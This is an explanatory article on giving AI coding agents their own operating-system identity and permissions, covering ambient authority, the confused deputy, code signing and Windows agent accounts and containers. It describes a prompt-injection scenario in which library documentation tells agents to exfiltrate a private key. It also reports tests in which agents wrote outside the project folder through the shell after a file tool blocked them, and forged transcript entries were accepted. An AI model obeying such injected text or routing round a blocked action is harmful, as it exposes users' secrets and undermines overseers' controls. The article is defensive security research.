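# AI agents as security principals in operating systems: tying an agent's permissions to its binary

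## What does an operating system know about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions, such as running commands or editing files. Coding agents are common on personal computers. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads the source code, edits it and runs the tests. The agent usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so it can open every file that person can, including files unrelated to the task.

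Security engineers call an actor a *principal* if a system can identify it and grant it permissions. A user account is a principal, and on some systems an application is too. Laptop operating systems mostly don't treat an AI agent as one. They could do so by identifying the agent by its *binary*, the executable file that the system loads to start a program, and giving that binary its own permissions instead of the user's. The system could identify the binary by a hash of its contents or by its code signature, a cryptographic mark that shows which publisher's key approved it. What this would add depends on what the system already checks when an agent acts.

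Alice, a software developer, opens a terminal on her laptop, starts a coding agent in a project's repository and asks it to repair a failing test. The language model runs on its provider's servers. The laptop runs the *harness*, the ordinary software that builds the model's input and executes the actions the model chooses. The harness sends the provider Alice's request, a description of the available tools and some text from the repository. The model's reply names an action, such as running the test suite. The harness then starts a shell, the shell starts the test program, and the harness includes the program's output in its next request to the model. This loop may run a hundred times before the test passes, and the agent may read files that Alice has never opened.

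The laptop also holds her browser profile, a second client's source code, and the private key she uses to log in to her employer's servers.

### One file read

When the harness tries to open Alice's private key, it has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, because a process cannot read the disk by itself. On Linux, the kernel decides whether to allow this. *Credentials in Linux*, Howells's page in the kernel documentation, describes the decision as a calculation from the process's credentials, the file's credentials and the requested action. The process has a user ID and a list of groups. The file has an owner's ID, a group ID and a short permission list, which sets whether the owner, the group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. Alice's user ID might be 1000. Her key file belongs to user 1000, and its permission list lets only the owner read it. The harness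 runs as user 1000 because Alice started it, so the kernel opens the file.

A new process starts with a copy of its parent's credentials. If the harness starts a shell and the shell starts a program that prints the key, that program also runs as user 1000 and passes the same check.

Windows does the same thing with different names. When Alice logs on, the system creates an access token that lists her privileges and the security identifiers for her account and groups. Every process that runs on her behalf has a copy, according to *Access tokens* in Microsoft's developer documentation. A file has a list of entries that each allow or deny certain rights to a user or group. According to Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects*, the system looks for entries that match the identifiers in the token. It checks them in order until they have allowed every right the program asked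 for, or until one entry denies any of those rights. According to Microsoft's *Access control lists*, everyone can access a file that has no list, but no one can access a file whose list is empty.

Neither calculation has an input for the program. If Alice had typed a command to print the key herself, the kernel would have compared the same two sets of numbers and reached the same result. (Windows and macOS do have further checks that depend on the program, chiefly for packaged apps and some private folders, but a command-line tool that Alice starts from a terminal mostly runs under the ordinary one.)

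The agent has *ambient authority*, meaning permissions that a program has merely because of who started it, without asking for or naming them. Nobody decided that the agent should have the key. The opposite ideal is *least privilege*, under which a program holds only the permissions its work requires. To repair a test, Alice's agent needs the repository, the build tools and a connection to the model's provider. Linux can enforce something closer to this through systems such as SELinux and Smack, which Howells describes as attaching labels to processes and files and looking up a rule for each pair of labels. However, somebody has to write the rule for the agent's program, which nobody has done on a typical developer's laptop.

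Audit logs also attribute the agent's actions to the user. On Windows, an administrator can attach a second list to a file, whose entries make the system record access attempts by a given user or group. If Alice's key file has such an entry for her account, the security log will name Alice whether she or the agent opens the file. Audit records often include the program's path and process number, which helps when the harness itself read the file. It helps much less when the harness started a shell and the shell started a standard copying tool, because Alice uses the same shell and tool. An investigator would have to trace the chain of parent processes back to the harness. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, list this among the limits of Linux for agents, noting that attribution across a chain of processes works only if software carefully passes an identifier along the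 whole chain.

### The confused deputy

Alice's text editor has the same ambient authority as her agent, but few people worry about the editor because she tells it which files to open. With the agent, a model selects the files after reading a large amount of text, most of which Alice did not write.

This exposes the agent to *prompt injection*, in which text in a document, web page or tool result makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. Alice's repository might include a library whose documentation tells coding agents to copy the private key into a "diagnostic report" and send it to some address. The harness includes this text in the model's input along with Alice's request. The outsider has no account on the laptop, but if the model complies, the harness opens the key file and the kernel treats this as user 1000 opening a file that user 1000 owns.

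The general problem is older than language models. It takes its name from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in the system directory where the compiler itself was stored, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

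The compiler's code was correct until the compiler received its licence. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. Blocking writes to other directories would not work, because users have good reasons to send output there. Blocking the compiler's own directory by name would not work either, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users may have legitimate access to the directory. A built-in list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added another one.

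Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some needed authority over things other than files. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen boolean operators. He came to prefer the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who has no right to the billing file has no token for that file to give.

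*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection as a confused deputy in this original sense, because untrusted input prompts a process to use the authority it holds from the user. The match is close but not exact. At Tymshare the attacker was the user, who had less authority than the compiler, whereas on Alice's laptop the attacker is a stranger and the agent has exactly Alice's authority. Prompt injection is also harder to fix. A programmer could rewrite the compiler to use one authority for statistics and another for debugging output, because each request came from a known line of code. A model receives Alice's request and the stranger's paragraph as one stretch of text, and no dependable marker links an action to the sentence that prompted it. An agent with its own identity and permissions could therefore still misuse those permissions, though it would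 have fewer of them than an agent with all of Alice's authority.

Linux already has one small defence of this type. When a process opens a file, the kernel stores that process's credentials with the open file and uses them for later operations. Howells explains that this is because the open file may be passed to a more privileged process. The defence does not help Alice, because her harness and her shell both run under her user ID.

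### Whose account should the agent use?

If the kernel distinguishes only between accounts, the natural approach is to choose the agent's account carefully. Attahri's 2026 post *Delegation as an OS Primitive* lists three usual choices: the user's own account, a service account, or an account unrelated to the user.

Running the agent as Alice is the default. It takes no preparation, and her tools, settings and logins all work. It also causes the problems described so far, from the exposed key to the log in which her actions look the same as her software's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats the equivalent practice on the web, where an agent drives a browser under a person's login, as impersonation, and recommends *delegation* instead. Delegation means granting part of one's own authority to another actor, who then acts on one's behalf. On the web, the access token that a service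 receives under delegation identifies both the user who delegated and the agent, so the record connects them from the first step. The ordinary file check on Alice's laptop has no field for the agent's identity.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person; database servers commonly run under one. If an agent has its own service account, the log identifies the agent, and an administrator can restrict the account to the files it needs. But the log no longer identifies Alice. If a colleague uses the same machine, both of them appear in the log under the same service account, which needs enough permissions for every task either might assign. Hardy's problem can also return in full, because if the account can read something that Alice cannot, she may be able to get it by asking the agent. Service accounts also suit programs whose behaviour their developers can predict. *Data Governance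 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as riskier than a service account because it chooses its actions at runtime from inputs the developer never saw, and because it can delegate to other agents.

Alice could instead create a second, ordinary user account on the laptop and run the agent there. This protects the private key well, because the new account, user 1001, fails the check that user 1000 passes. But it leaves the agent with almost nothing to work with. Alice must share the repository with the new account, and the files the agent creates in the repository may belong to user 1001, in which case she has to adjust permissions before she can edit them. The agent also lacks her login for the code-hosting service, and if she copies it across, she restores some of the authority she had just taken away. The operating system has no record that user 1001 works for user 1000,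 on what task, or until when. Windows has begun to offer separate accounts for agents, which automate part of this setup.

In all three accounts, the operating system lacks information about the authority delegated to an agent. Sharma and Shah observe that identity in Linux centres on users and processes and does not model "delegation for a specific goal". Nor does it easily express limits on the details of an action. For example, Alice might want the agent to push code to one branch and never to another, but file permissions cannot express that rule. They still recommend mapping each agent to a stable principal in the operating system, for ownership and attribution, and keeping the finer rules in software above it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, identify a related gap in filters on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. An agent may present valid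 credentials and open files, but the filter has no information about who built the running code or who authorised it. Attahri proposes filling the gap with a five-part delegation record.

### No second level inside the agent

An agent's makers could in principle supply the separation themselves, for instance by giving text from a web page less power over actions than a request from Alice. In October 2026 Li and colleagues reported that widely used agents have no such separation. Processors have privilege levels, or rings, with the kernel at ring 0 and ordinary programs at ring 3. The paper's title applies this to the inside of the agent, where a user's request, a downloaded file and a tool's output all lead to actions at one level of authority. (Towards the laptop's real kernel the agent remains an ordinary process.)

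They treated the agent as if it were an operating system, since it too manages files, processes and network connections for several activities at once. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks and searched product documentation, source code and the research literature for a counterpart to each. The products were three command-line coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT.

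| Verdict | Meaning | All 116 mechanisms | The 8 for identity and privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | 0 |
| Degraded | Present, but safe only while the model obeys its instructions or nobody takes a route around the check | 26 | 2 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | 4 |
| Mutated | Exists with a different meaning, so the usual guarantees fail | 14 | 2 |

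The entry for user identity is among the missing ones: the agent is simply the user.

The totals call for some caution because the researchers judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms through their own analysis of documentation and design. The count of 65 missing mechanisms also does not measure risk, since it gives an absent disk quota the same weight as an absent privilege boundary.

Li and colleagues tested 25 more mechanisms directly, in thirteen experiments on the three command-line agents. Each run used a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, which shows whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In others, a real model chose the actions, with the same model used for all three products and each case repeated five times. Sixteen verdicts stayed the same, seven became more precise,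 and two changed from "missing" to "degraded".

Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. Its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote outside the folder through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, could write outside the folder exactly when their parent could in all 45 runs. The agents' own transcripts were too weak as evidence to make up for the poor system log, because Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite theirs in bypass mode, and all three products accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session.

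Bypass mode is the least protected setting. By default, Codex CLI runs inside a sandbox that the kernel enforces, and Claude Code asks for approval before it writes outside the folder. Li and colleagues count these as real limits on the agent as a whole, but they object that such a limit applies equally to every action inside it, whether it began with Alice or with a paragraph in a library's documentation. They tested only particular versions of the products, running without a person at the keyboard, and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

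They conclude that a dependable check has to sit outside the model, because a rule in the prompt is part of the same input as the text it is supposed to control. The kernel is outside the model, but it can only enforce distinctions that its identifiers encode. In one experiment, under all three agents, a process read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Environment variables often contain secret keys.

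## How can a program's code serve as its identity?

Before the laptop can give Alice's agent its own permissions, it needs a rule for recognising the agent. The rule has to keep working as the program changes, because a coding agent may update itself every few days, and each update replaces the installed file with a different one. If the rule is too strict, the agent loses its permissions with every update and Alice has to grant them again, but if it is too loose, some other program can use them.

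A *code identity* is an identity computed from the program itself, using either its hash or its signature and name. Operating systems also identify programs by their location on the disk, or by a label that an administrator attaches to the file. Each of these four schemes maps a file to an identifier. The system stores permissions under that identifier and treats files with the same identifier as the same principal.

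### Four ways to name a program

The simplest way to identify a program is by its file path, such as `/usr/local/bin/agent`. AppArmor, a Linux security module that Ubuntu enables by default, finds the rules for a program this way. It doesn't use the file's contents, so this is secure only if trusted people and programs alone can write to that location. That is a reasonable assumption for a system directory that only an administrator can change, but not if the installer put the agent in Alice's home directory, where any program she runs, including the agent itself, can replace the file.

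A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest. The program's name is the digest of its binary. To forge this name, an attacker would have to construct a different file with the same digest, and for SHA-256 nobody knows a method much better than trying about 2^256 candidates. The scheme therefore assumes that the hash function remains secure. It also assumes that whoever put the digest in the rule had a genuine copy of the program, though some systems, such as the agent sandbox OpenShell, trust the first digest they encounter.

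A program can keep the same name across versions if its publisher signs each one. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The program's name is the pair (K, n), where K is the public key and n is the application's name. A file has this name if it carries a signature that is valid under K and covers both n and the digest of the file's contents. Anyone can copy n, but only someone who can use the private key can make the signature. This scheme assumes that the publisher keeps the private key secret and that the system has connected K to the right publisher. A thief who copies the private key can forge the name, and so can an employee who controls the signing server. Where systems recognise publishers by certificates instead of fixed keys, an attacker could also trick a certificate authority into issuing a certificate in the publisher's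 name.

With the fourth scheme, an administrator attaches a label to the file, and the file system stores it alongside the contents. The label can mean whatever the administrator wants, such as "coding agents that may read client code". The scheme assumes that the administrator chose the right file and that the system protects both the label and the contents afterwards. Anyone who can relabel files, or write to a file that already has the label, can forge the name.

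### Connecting a digest to a name

The idea of treating programs as principals is over thirty years old. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops a logic for working out who is responsible for a request. In its central relation, A "speaks for" B, written A ⇒ B, if a statement from A justifies believing that B makes the same statement. For example, an encryption key speaks for its owner, and the line from a terminal speaks for the person typing at it.

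In this logic a program is a role that a machine adopts. If Alice's laptop is N and the agent is P, the agent's requests come from the principal "N as P", which is weaker than N alone. The role could be the program's whole text, but that is far too long, so Lampson and colleagues use the program's digest D instead. People can't read digests, and each version of a program has a different one, so the researchers define a program by its specification instead of its text, give it a readable name P, and record the statement D ⇒ P. When version 2 comes out with digest D₂, somebody adds D₂ ⇒ P. Access lists mention only "N as P", so nobody has to edit them.

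They also describe how to load a program under this scheme. Suppose Alice's shell asks the laptop to start P. The operating system creates a process, looks P up in the file system and copies the program into the process. If the operating system trusts the file system to hold the right program under that name, it lets the process act as "N as P" immediately, which amounts to identification by path. Otherwise, it computes the program's digest D, looks for credentials that prove D ⇒ P, and grants the identity only if they are valid. The operating system doesn't need to show the credentials to anyone else, because whoever accepts requests from "N as P" already relies on the laptop to report correctly which program it is running.

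Somebody still has to be entitled to state that D ⇒ P. Taos, a research operating system that nearly 80 people used daily for a year, handled this in a way close to modern code signing. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes how a central authority signed one statement per program, naming a user who could approve versions of it, rather than signing a statement for every version. For the text editor Emacs, that user acted as "emacs-owner" and signed an image certificate for each new version, stating that its digest spoke for the name "emacs". Taos stored the certificate with the executable file. When loading the program, it checked that the certificate matched the digest and that the signer controlled the name.

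Wobber and colleagues measured a hashing time of 6 milliseconds per kilobyte on their hardware, so a 100-megabyte agent would have taken about ten minutes to hash. A current laptop can hash one that size in under a second.

Taos also shows how a system can lose a detailed identity after computing it. Many existing applications could handle only simple names, so Taos had rules for shortening longer ones. One rule shortened "B for A", meaning B acting on behalf of A, to just A. A request from "Alice's laptop running the agent, for Alice" would therefore reach such an application as a request from Alice.

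### Android, macOS, Windows and SELinux

Android uses the same kernel check as Alice's laptop, but its user IDs identify apps instead of people. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system assigns each app a unique user ID and runs it in its own process. If an agent has ID 10123 and a mail app has ID 10124, the agent can't open the mail app's private files, just as a second user on Alice's laptop can't open her private key. A shell that the agent starts can't open the mail app's files either. Android has since added more barriers, including a filter on system calls in Android 8 and a separate SELinux sandbox for each app built for Android 9 or later.

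The app's signature determines who can use its ID. When Alice installs an app, the phone checks that the signature matches the certificate inside the app's file. If no app with the same name is present, the phone assigns a new user ID and stores the certificate. Otherwise, it treats the new file as an update and compares the signatures of the two versions. Android Police (2018) explains that the phone allows the update only if the signatures match. The updated app keeps its user ID and therefore its files. An outsider can publish an app with the same name, but Alice's phone will not install it over the original.

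This check confirms that an update was signed with the same key as the installed app, but it does not identify the publisher. According to Android's documentation on app signing, developers can sign their own certificates, and the system does not check them with a certificate authority. The first app that Alice installs under a name therefore determines which key can sign its updates. If she installs an impostor first, her phone will reject the genuine app as an update.

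Tying an app to one key causes trouble when the publisher loses the key. Before Android 9, every update had to carry the same certificate, which is why *MASTG-KNOW-0003*, part of OWASP's mobile app security testing guide, recommends certificates valid for at least 25 years. A publisher that lost its key had to create a new listing in the Play Store. Android 9 introduced key rotation, which Android's *APK signature scheme v3* describes as a chain of certificates in which each one signs the next. A phone that has the old certificate on record can follow the chain to the new one and keep treating the app as the same principal. The publisher still needs the old key to sign the new certificate, so rotation helps more with a planned change than with a lost key. After rotation, the old key should no longer be able to sign updates, because Android's *APK signature scheme v3.1* notes that this would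 defeat the purpose of rotating.

An Android identity can also cover more than one program. Two apps signed with the same key can request a shared user ID, which in effect makes the publisher the principal. This option is deprecated as of Android 13.

On macOS, the publisher writes the rule for recognising its program into the program's signature. Apple's 2016 guide *Understanding the Code Signature* divides the signature into three parts. The first is the seal, a set of digests that the signing software makes by hashing the executable, the resources and other parts of the app. The second is a digital signature, which the software makes by signing the seal with the publisher's private key. The third is a set of requirements, which contains the publisher's rule, and the seal protects this set too. To check the app, macOS computes the digests again and compares them with the signed ones.

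The most important of these is the *designated requirement*, which Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* defines as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code the verifier has seen before. For Apple Mail, the requirement might be that Apple signed the program and that its identifier is `com.apple.Mail`. A new version that meets this requirement is still Mail, even if the executable is completely different. For other publishers, the requirement usually combines the program's identifier with a Team ID, a ten-character string that Apple puts in the certificates it issues. A publisher can therefore get a new key and certificate without changing its programs' identities. Android also allows a publisher to change keys, but it relies on the old key to approve the new one, while macOS relies on Apple to recognise the publisher as the same team.

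The macOS keychain, which stores passwords and cryptographic keys, uses this identity to control access. When a program saves a secret there, macOS automatically lets that program read it again and recognises later versions by their designated requirement. If Alice's login key were in the keychain instead of an ordinary file, her agent could not read it merely by running as Alice. *Explicit Requirement Satisfied*, a post on the developer's blog Indie Stack, reports that if an app fails its own designated requirement, the keychain denies it access to its own data until the user approves. The keychain asks again at the next access even if the user selects "Always Allow".

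macOS falls back on the hash if a program has no publisher. A program that Alice compiles herself normally gets an "ad hoc" signature, which contains digests but no certificate, and its designated requirement is its own digest. Each time she rebuilds an open-source agent, macOS sees a new program.

Windows identifies a packaged app by its package family name, which combines the app's name with a short hash of the publisher's name. For Microsoft's calculator this is `Microsoft.WindowsCalculator_8wekyb3d8bbwe`. The publisher's name in the package has to match the name in the signing certificate. The family name doesn't include the version number, so an update leaves the identity unchanged. Some packaged apps run in an AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows. For these apps, Windows computes a security identifier from the family name and adds it to the process's access token. An agent in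 an AppContainer could then read a file only if the file's access list allowed both its user and either the agent or a group of apps that includes it.

Windows bases package identity on the publisher's name, not its key, so a publisher can change keys freely but may lose that identity when the company changes its legal name. An impostor would need a certificate in the publisher's name that the laptop trusts. Package identity alone doesn't restrict a program. A packaged desktop app can run outside an AppContainer with all of the user's authority.

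SELinux identifies a program by the label on its file rather than by anything computed from its contents. Suppose an administrator labels the agent's file `agent_exec_t` and writes rules for processes labelled `agent_t`. A process's label is called its domain, and Alice's shell might run in the domain `user_t`. When the shell executes the agent's file, the kernel applies a transition rule for `user_t` and `agent_exec_t` that puts the new process in `agent_t`. It then checks that `user_t` may execute the file, that `user_t` may switch to `agent_t`, and that `agent_exec_t` is a permitted entry point for `agent_t`. The last check stops Alice from entering `agent_t` through a different program and using the agent's permissions for something else.

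Programs that the agent starts stay in `agent_t` unless another rule moves them. The standard copying tool therefore runs under the agent's restrictions when the agent starts it and under Alice's when she does. The process still has Alice's user ID, so it must also pass the ordinary file check.

An update can lose a program's label if the installer creates a new file, which normally gets a label based on its directory until the package manager or an administrator restores the right one. The restoring tool looks up that label in a table of paths, so identifying a program by its label partly depends on identifying it by its path.

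### Naming the program together with its user

The files a program can open should depend on who is running it as well as on the program's identity. Alice and a colleague might run the same signed agent on the same machine, and her copy should not be able to read his repository. With an AppContainer, Windows checks the user and the app separately. Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, combined the user, the app, and the programs that had run between them in a single name.

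*Authorizing Applications in Singularity* (Wobber, Yumerefendi and colleagues, 2007) gave every process exactly one principal, which could not change while the process ran. When one program starts another, the new principal's name is the parent's name, a plus sign and the new program's name. A program can also add a role after an @ sign, and the login program does this to record which user it has authenticated. On Alice's laptop, the copying tool `cp` runs as user 1000 whether she or her agent starts it. In Singularity, it would run as `login@alice + shell + cp` if she started it herself and as `login@alice + shell + agent + cp` if her agent did.

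Access lists in Singularity are patterns that must match the whole name. Alice's repository could have the pattern `login@alice (+!)*`, where `!` stands for any program and `*` allows any number of them. This would admit the agent and everything it starts. Her private key could have `login@alice + shell + ssh`, which admits only the remote-login program `ssh`, started directly from her shell. If the agent started `ssh`, the name would include the agent and the match would fail. The match would also fail if Alice ran the version-control program Git and Git started `ssh`, so that case would need another pattern. Wobber and colleagues considered putting more into the name, such as a program's parameters, but decided that useful access rules would become too hard to write.

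The name of a program includes its publisher's internet domain, so a pattern can also accept all programs from one publisher. In the design, the system grants the name only if the program has valid signatures on its code and on its manifest, a file that describes the program and the components it depends on. The researchers had not yet implemented manifest signatures or a way to certify publishers, so their prototype tested the naming and the access rules but not the connection between a program's name and its code. Performance was not an obstacle, since a check on a 2 GHz processor took about a microsecond or less if the system had cached the result, and less than a millisecond even for a completely new pattern.

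Many agent harnesses are scripts in languages such as Python or JavaScript, so the binary that the system loads is the interpreter. If the system identifies only the binary, every Python program on the laptop is the same principal. Singularity addressed this by having the interpreter adopt the script as a role, giving names like `script-engine@script`. This works if the interpreter correctly identifies the script.

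An agent may also send a request to a service that is already running, such as a build server. The agent did not start the service, so the agent's name is missing from the service's chain. Singularity lets a process explicitly enable delegation on a communication channel before passing the channel to the service. Requests that the service makes over that channel then carry both names, and an access list can take both into account.

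Singularity also fixed all of a process's code at startup, so the name covered everything the process could execute. Most systems give a weaker guarantee. In its 2016 guide, Apple warned that code injected through a memory error could still run, because macOS checked the app only at launch.

### One update and two attacks

The differences between the four schemes are clearer when the file changes. Suppose Alice has granted permissions to version 1 of her agent, and in each of three cases a new file replaces it at the same path. In the first, the publisher releases version 2. In the second, an attacker who can write to the agent's location replaces the program with a modified copy that has no valid signature. In the third, a thief steals the publisher's signing key and sends out a malicious build through the normal update channel.

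| File | Path | Hash | Publisher key and name | Administrator's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Same principal | Same principal | Same principal | Same principal |
| Legitimate update | Same | Different | Same | Same, if the installer restores the label |
| Modified copy without a valid signature | Same | Different | Different | Same, if the attacker writes into the labelled file |
| Malicious build signed with the stolen key | Same | Different | Same | Same, if the installer restores the label |

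A path rule accepts all four files, so it is only as safe as the directory. A label is little safer against someone who can write to the file, but it lets an administrator record a decision about the program. Both schemes can work well if ordinary programs, including the agent, cannot modify the installed file.

The hash matches only one exact file, and it is the only scheme in the table that rejects both attacks. But it also rejects every real update, because an update changes the file too. Somebody has to approve each new digest. If the agent updates every few days, Alice would have to approve a digest that often, and she can't tell by looking at one whether it belongs to the real update. The publisher could sign a list of good digests, but then she would be relying on the publisher's signature.

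Hashes cause other problems when a program has to prove its identity to another machine. *Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) examines these problems for *attestation*, in which a component the verifier trusts provides evidence of which code is running. Usually, a security chip certifies the hashes of all the software the computer has loaded. The verifier needs a list of acceptable hashes, which can lock users into a few approved programs. Sending the hashes also reveals exactly what software somebody uses. A hash taken at launch does not adequately describe a program whose behaviour depends on its inputs, as an agent's does.

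The last problem also applies to signatures. Sirer and colleagues classify approved hashes, vendor signatures and lists of trusted names as trust by fiat, because somebody just declares the program acceptable. They built an operating system called Nexus that can also accept evidence about what a program can do. In their example, a process requests access to a sensitive file, which it must not leak to the disk or the network. The process can qualify if a company certifies the program's hash. It can also qualify if a separate analysis program examines the connections between processes and reports that no path leads from this process to the file system or the network. That report can be true of both version 1 and version 2 of the program, without anyone approving a new hash.

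Alice's agent could not qualify this way, because it has to contact the model's provider over the network. Nexus could instead place a monitor between the agent and the rest of the system to inspect the agent's messages and block some of them. In either case, somebody has to decide which properties are sufficient, and Nexus has to verify that the analysis program or the monitor is genuine, which it can do using a hash or a signature. Nexus therefore still needs code identity, but for a smaller program that may change less often.

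Commercial systems mostly rely on the publisher's signature, because an updated program then keeps its permissions without Alice having to approve it again. But this means trusting everything signed with the publisher's key. The malicious build in the table counts as the same principal as version 1, at least until somebody revokes the certificate and the laptop receives the revocation. The same is true of an old version with a known security flaw, unless the system separately blocks downgrades, and of an honest update that changes what the agent does, for example by sending more of the repository to the provider. Alice might study version 1 carefully before giving it access to her employer's code, but her decision also covers versions that the publisher has not written yet.

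## What do operating systems give agents today?

Windows can already recognise a signed app and give it its own permissions. But the security design for agents that Microsoft published in October 2025 bases their permissions on the user account. The agent's signature determines only whether it may use the new features.

The design accompanied Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that looks at the screen and operates ordinary apps by clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) set four conditions for agents that use the new features: a separate account, limited starting permissions, a signature from a trusted source, and compliance with Microsoft's existing privacy commitments.

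### Windows agent accounts

Each agent runs under an *agent account*, a separate standard user account that Windows creates for it, without administrator rights. Alice can share a folder with this account as she would with a relative who uses the same laptop. Windows checks access as usual, but the agent's token contains its own identifier instead of Alice's, so the agent can open her files only if their access lists allow its account. Windows also attributes the agent's actions to that account, which makes them easy to tell apart from hers.

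Alice could have created a second account like this by hand, but Windows does this for her and adds an agent workspace. In the preview, the workspace was a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent could click through one app while Alice typed in another. The agent could see little of what she was doing. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a session is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. Microsoft also promised to apply its usual rules for security fixes to the workspace boundary, so it should treat a way of breaking out as a flaw to repair.

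Windows treats the agent much like another person using the computer, which sometimes causes problems. Among the preview's known issues, Microsoft listed a shutdown warning that "Someone else is still using this PC" when the other user was Copilot. On some company laptops, management profiles for agent accounts remained in the users' folder after the agent had finished.

The preview gave agents broader starting permissions than the principle suggests. The agent features were off by default and only an administrator could turn them on, but the setting applied to every user of the computer. Windows then gave agents read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards, which Microsoft documented in December 2025, prompt the user first. For each agent, Alice can always allow access, decide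 each time, or refuse, but her choice covers all six folders together. The agent can also open any folder that all authenticated users can open, and run any app installed for all users.

Suppose Alice's coding agent ran under such an account. Her private key would normally be in `.ssh` and her browser profile in `AppData`. Both are inside her user profile but outside the six folders, so the agent couldn't open either. If she keeps all her projects in Documents, an agent that needs one repository also gets access to the second client's source code. If she keeps them elsewhere in her profile, the agent can't reach the repository until she shares it. She can share just that folder and refuse access to the six, which would suit the task much better than the default.

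Microsoft's design also requires that an agent never have more permissions than the user who started it. The file check alone doesn't enforce this, because it uses only the agent's account. If an administrator gave that account access to files that Alice can't open, this would recreate the problem with service accounts.

### What Windows uses the signature for

Microsoft requires agents to be signed so that Windows can block malicious or badly behaved ones, using certificate validation and antivirus software. The signature doesn't grant access to any files, so a validly signed agent can't use the repository until Alice shares it. Two agents signed by the same publisher still have separate accounts, so she can share the repository with one and not the other.

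Windows therefore stores an agent's permissions separately from the evidence about its program. This makes updates easy, since a new version can run under the same account with the same folder lists. But Windows also has to ensure that the right program runs under the account. Microsoft's two descriptions of the preview don't explain how it does this, or what happens to the account if the agent's publisher changes.

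The requirement also covers only agents that integrate with Windows. A command-line agent that Alice downloads and starts from a terminal doesn't need an agent account to edit her files, because it already runs under hers. Windows may check the downloaded program in other ways, but it won't move the program to an account with fewer permissions just because a language model is choosing its actions.

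Windows also restricts the tools that agents use. Many of these are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to apps and data, and developers can register them with Windows as "agent connectors". From the same December builds, Windows asks the user before letting an agent use a connector, and runs connectors inside the agent workspace by default. If a connector ran as Alice instead, an agent confined to its own account could use it to open the file, making the connector another confused deputy.

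### Microsoft Execution Containers

A separate desktop suits an agent that fills in forms, but it is awkward for one that needs Alice's compiler, settings and repository. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), previewed in June 2026 and generally available since 7 October 2026, is a software library that developers can build into their agents. The developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and MXC sets up a container that enforces the list.

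Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes a coding agent that updates a website. The agent needs to edit the site's repository and read the production server's configuration. It might try to change the configuration to finish faster, but the container should block the change.

The list is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. In the project's README file, which Microsoft published in June 2026, an example runs a short Python program. The program can read the developer tools and write temporary files, but it can't use an outside network connection and must finish within thirty seconds. Other settings control the clipboard and the display. For Alice's task, the developer would add the repository to the writable folders and the test libraries to the readable ones. Her private key wouldn't be on either list, so a command that tried to print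 it would fail even though she owns the file.

The policy in that example identifies the program only by the command that starts it, without a hash or a publisher's name. Whoever starts the container decides which permissions go with which command, and a different program started with the same policy would have the same access.

The container also restricts only what the developer puts in it. MXC can hold a single command, a plugin, the harness or the whole agent. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run in containers. The harness there still has all of Alice's permissions. If it reads files itself and sends only shell commands to the container, the container won't stop a bad read. Li and colleagues found the opposite gap in Gemini CLI's shell tool. To close both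 gaps, a developer would have to run the file tool in a container too, or put the entire harness in one.

Windows doesn't apply any of this to an agent whose developer hasn't adopted MXC. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, a French report on the October release, listed GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw among the products that already supported MXC, with Anthropic's Claude Code due to follow.

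### Four containers, one new account

MXC offers four types of container, and they differ in whether Windows sees the agent as somebody else.

| Container | How it separates the work | Windows identity | Status after the October 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricts a process within the user's own environment | The user's account, with restrictions | Available |
| Session | Gives the work its own Windows session, desktop and clipboard | A separate account | Available |
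| WSL | Runs a Linux container through the Windows Subsystem for Linux | No separate Windows account described | Available |
| Micro-VM | Runs the work in a small virtual machine, using the processor's hardware support | No separate Windows account described | Experimental |

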